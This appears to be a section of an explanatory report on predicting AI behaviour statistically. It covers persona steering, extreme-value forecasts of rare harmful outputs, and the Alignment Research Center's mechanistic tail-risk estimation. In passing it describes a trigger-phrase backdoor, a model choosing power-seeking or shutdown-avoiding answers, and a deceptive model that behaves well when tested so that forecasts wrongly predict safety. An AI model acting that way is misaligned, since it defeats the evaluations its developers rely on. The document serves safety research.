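With a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model gives the persona's answer 5% of the time after one example, 27% after nine, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. Steering the model towards the persona with m = 1 lowers the flipping point from 16 examples to nine, and steering it away with m = −1 raises it to 25. The curve is steep but smooth, so the flipping points are "phase boundaries", as Bigelow and colleagues call them, only in the looser sense.

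Most of their results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They repeatedly set aside some steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the model's answers at those they had set aside. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples needed to flip the model. The formula also worked for a task without personas, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news.

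Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions on data they had not used for fitting, but the predictions are modest. They fill in gaps for a persona already measured at other strengths. A new persona or model needs its own constants, so only the form of the law transfers, and not to every model. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In the other models it usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the formula failed when the steering was too strong. For Llama, the limit was a strength of about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two.

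Developers can set the steering strength, but users choose the prompt. In the invented example, a prompt with 100 examples makes the persona's answer nearly certain. Bringing its rate back down to 5% would take a steering strength of about −9, far outside the range in which steering was predictable for Llama. A developer could use such a formula to decide how many examples to allow in a prompt, but only for a persona that had already been measured. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits a model's average behaviour over many questions better than it fits the raw data.

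## Whether laws about averages can cover rare and adversarial cases

Bigelow and colleagues could predict how many examples in a prompt would flip a model's behavior, but only on average over many questions. Sometimes a single answer matters more. A reader responding to the August 2025 essay raised this objection, noting that a one-sentence rhyme can defeat safety training. The objection applies to any single variable averaged over a whole network. The reader also doubted that alignment failures show up as one number drifting past a threshold, and thought they were more likely to be narrow exploits and odd correlations in unusual cases. Those failures would occur at the same level of detail as the features and circuits that the essay described as too messy.

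### Typical microstates and untypical inputs

The laws of thermodynamics are reliable despite rare exceptions because almost all the microstates that share a macrostate behave alike, a property physicists call typicality. The probability of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of molecules grows. Ten molecules will all be in the left half of their container one time in 1,024, and 23 molecules about one time in 8 million.

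The chance that all the molecules of a gas are in the left half of their container falls exponentially with the number of molecules. No comparable law ties a neural network's failure rate to its size. A model with a hundred billion weights might fail on one input in ten million, which is about the chance of finding all the molecules in the left half when the gas has only 23 of them.

The average loss would not reveal rare failures. If a model's loss were 2 on ordinary text and 20 on one passage in ten million, the bad passages would raise the average by only 0.0000018. The difference in loss between a model of Gopher's size and one of the best size for the same compute was 0.019, about ten thousand times larger.

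Ordinary testing would probably miss rare failures too. If a model fails at a rate p, the probability that it passes all 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A developer who sees no failures can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
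|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

If the true failure rate were one in ten million, a billion uses would produce about 100 failures, but 10,000 tests would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Statistical laws can describe extremes as well as averages. Hydrologists use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from the largest floods in a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to language models.

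Their method depends on a language model choosing its tokens partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester who samples one answer per query will usually see no difference between a query with a probability of 0.1% and one with a probability of zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues likewise complain in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations look for inputs that yield harmful outputs and disregard the rare outputs that a model can give to any input.

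The forecast takes six steps.

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p for the behaviour in question.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. The highest score is one in 1,000, the second highest is two in 1,000, and so on.
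5. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to, say, one in 100,000.
6. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples follows one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of samples above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against the score is a straight line.

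Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the scaling laws for training. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a kind of optimisation, with −log p for that query corresponding to the loss, so −log p might fall as a power of the number of queries. Because this is only an analogy, support for the line has to come from tests.

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of ¾. Another tenfold increase would reduce it to 2.25, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is about 0.56%.

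| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer during the deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.005% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

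### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Elicitation probability was usually the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. Across two Claude models and their base models, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Using 1,000 queries instead of 100 cut the line's typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

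A forecast with an error that large would be useless for a steam engine, but these probabilities were very small and ranged over many orders of magnitude. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The straight-line forecast underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the bell-curve forecast in 72%. The straight line was also much better at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, where it was typically wrong by a factor of about six, compared with about 4,500 for the bell curve.

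The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller but more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword that indicated harm. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this three times out of four.

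They also forecast misaligned behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. Under these prompts, the model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. Answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what a model does when it is free to act.

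The reader's objection therefore holds for averages but not for every aggregate quantity. The slope and height of the fitted line are macroscopic, since they are defined without reference to features or circuits, and they describe the rare event directly. A developer could use them to forecast a failure before any user sees it. But someone has to specify the behaviour first and fit a separate line for each behaviour and model.

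The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries already belong to the extreme tail. The model described earlier writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, but if none of the 1,000 test queries contains that phrase, their scores won't reflect its effect. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, since checking longer ones would take millions or billions of queries. They argue that forecasting for billions requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the scaling-law fits agreed over the measured range and diverged widely beyond it, which is a reason to be less confident.

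### Calculating a rare event from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probabilities of rare failures without waiting for near-failures to appear in a sample. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training for good average performance does not control rare disasters, and that the space of inputs may be too large to search for them.

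Knowing how a system works can make a tiny probability easy to calculate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions are met, each of which is met by one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by testing whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. This calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same rare inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The derivation of the ideal gas law makes the same kind of assumption about molecules, where it is much better justified.

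The centre doesn't expect people to understand the structure it uses. An explanation of a network might be as long and unreadable as the network itself, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the probability. Like a microscopic account and unlike the thermodynamic approach, this method uses every weight. But it would not fail, as the study of circuits might, if circuits turned out to be too complicated for people to understand.

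The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets one rule for what the centre calls a mechanistic estimate, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a program outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would include those 100 results but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged until it had a structural reason to change it.

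### Results against plain sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first test, on small language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, using two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal numbers (its activations) and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the token. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

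*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. The main extrapolation method splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 real activations become a million artificial ones. This treats the two pieces as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and the method tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

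Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of eight rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. Its estimates were less biased than the extrapolation method's. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat extrapolation in two of the three models and nearly tied in the other. When underestimates were penalised much more, extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it despite its bias. Both methods still depend on how well an assumed distribution describes real activations.

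In May 2026 the centre reported a method that beat sampling more clearly, on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output without running it on any input. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the plain networks described at the start of this report. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the 2024 paper, is a different researcher.)

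Suppose a single unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum follows the same bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so a table gives the chance that it exceeds 5, about one in 3.5 million, without any sampling. In a real network, the nonlinear operations distort the bell curve, so the algorithm also tracks quantities called cumulants. The first two kinds are the averages and the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm uses the weights to approximate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

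Wu and colleagues apply statistical mechanics to one particular network. They take its weights as given and average over the inputs, whereas most theories of random networks average over the weights, and Gardner averaged over training examples. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

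The new algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues created such an event by replacing the last operation with a test of whether a unit's value exceeded 3. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below about one in 5,695. When the probability is a hundred times smaller than that, sampling's typical error is ten times the probability itself. The new algorithm, using about as much arithmetic, was off by less than 30% at that probability. It continued to beat the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

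These networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The paper compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and describes the next step as likely to be much harder. The method did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers when it tracked the most cumulants. It often ran more slowly than sampling because nobody had optimised the code. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot.

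Even very small trained networks remain difficult to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes its models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters, as uninterpreted. In *returning to arc*, the centre's executive director calls its research agenda "an ambitious bet". One critic of the agenda thinks that good estimates of very low probabilities may be impossible, but expects much simpler tools of the same kind to be useful in training.

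### Inputs that somebody chose

All these forecasts describe inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Even Jones and colleagues' adversaries draw all their queries from the same source instead of adapting to the model's answers. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary input in ten million, and one use in 100,000 comes from somebody who has already found an input that makes it fail. A billion uses will then produce about 10,000 failures instead of 100, although the model and its ordinary users haven't changed. Boilers had a similar problem, because a boiler bursts at its worst flaw even if its plates are strong on average.

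A small enough estimated average failure rate can still limit how often an adversary causes failures. If no input is more than k times as likely to come from the adversary as from the distribution used for the estimate, the adversary's failure rate is at most k times the estimate. The hardest case is an adversary who always sends the same prompt. If each token of a 20-token prompt had a probability of 13.5%, the whole prompt would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Proving that the average failure rate is lower than that would rule out failure on this prompt, provided that the model always gives the same answer to it. For 100 tokens, the figure is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Sampling could not establish rates this low, which helps explain why Wu and Hilton treat the estimation of tiny probabilities as a route to better worst-case performance.

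Physics has laws for exceptions as well as typical behaviour. In 1910 Einstein inverted Boltzmann's entropy formula to get the probability of a fluctuation, which is proportional to e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the change in entropy. When 23 molecules gather in the left half of a container, ΔS is −23k log 2, so the probability is one in 8 million, the same as counting gives. Physicists can therefore use entropy, a macroscopic quantity, to calculate the chance of something nobody has seen. Jones and colleagues use their line similarly, but they have to fit its slope, while physicists can derive theirs.

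Einstein's formula assumes that nobody is selecting molecules. Maxwell imagined a being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules and lets through only the unusual ones. The demon doesn't change the laws of motion, but it uses information about individual molecules to make a very improbable outcome certain. A person who searches for an input that makes a model fail is doing something similar. This is an analogy and not a result about networks, but it shows where the statistics stop applying.

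Maxwell's demon doesn't break the second law, because erasing the information it uses gives off heat. In 1929 Leo Szilard considered a box with one molecule. A demon that learns which half holds the molecule can insert a piston and get up to kT log 2 of work as the molecule pushes the piston back. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory gives off at least kT log 2 of heat, and Charles Bennett later used this to show that the demon loses its gain when it clears its memory for the next round.

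No known law sets a similar minimum on the effort needed to find an input that makes a network fail. Picking one input out of ten million takes only about 23 bits of information. A blind search would need about ten million attempts on average, but a search guided by knowledge of the model might need far fewer. A developer therefore cannot infer from a low failure rate on random inputs how much effort an adversary would need. The separation of scales that Greenspan and colleagues hope to find would help more in its strict form, because its limit would hold for any input the adversary chose.

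The model itself can also be the adversary. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would show low elicitation probabilities throughout the test, and a line fitted to them would wrongly predict safety. The Alignment Research Center argues that researchers can safely learn about the world's data from samples, because nothing has optimised nature to fool them. But training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, so the centre wants to study the model by calculation rather than sampling.

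Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a computation in this way, no analysis of the finished network would find it, even with complete access to the weights. The centre therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the centre does not yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial case.
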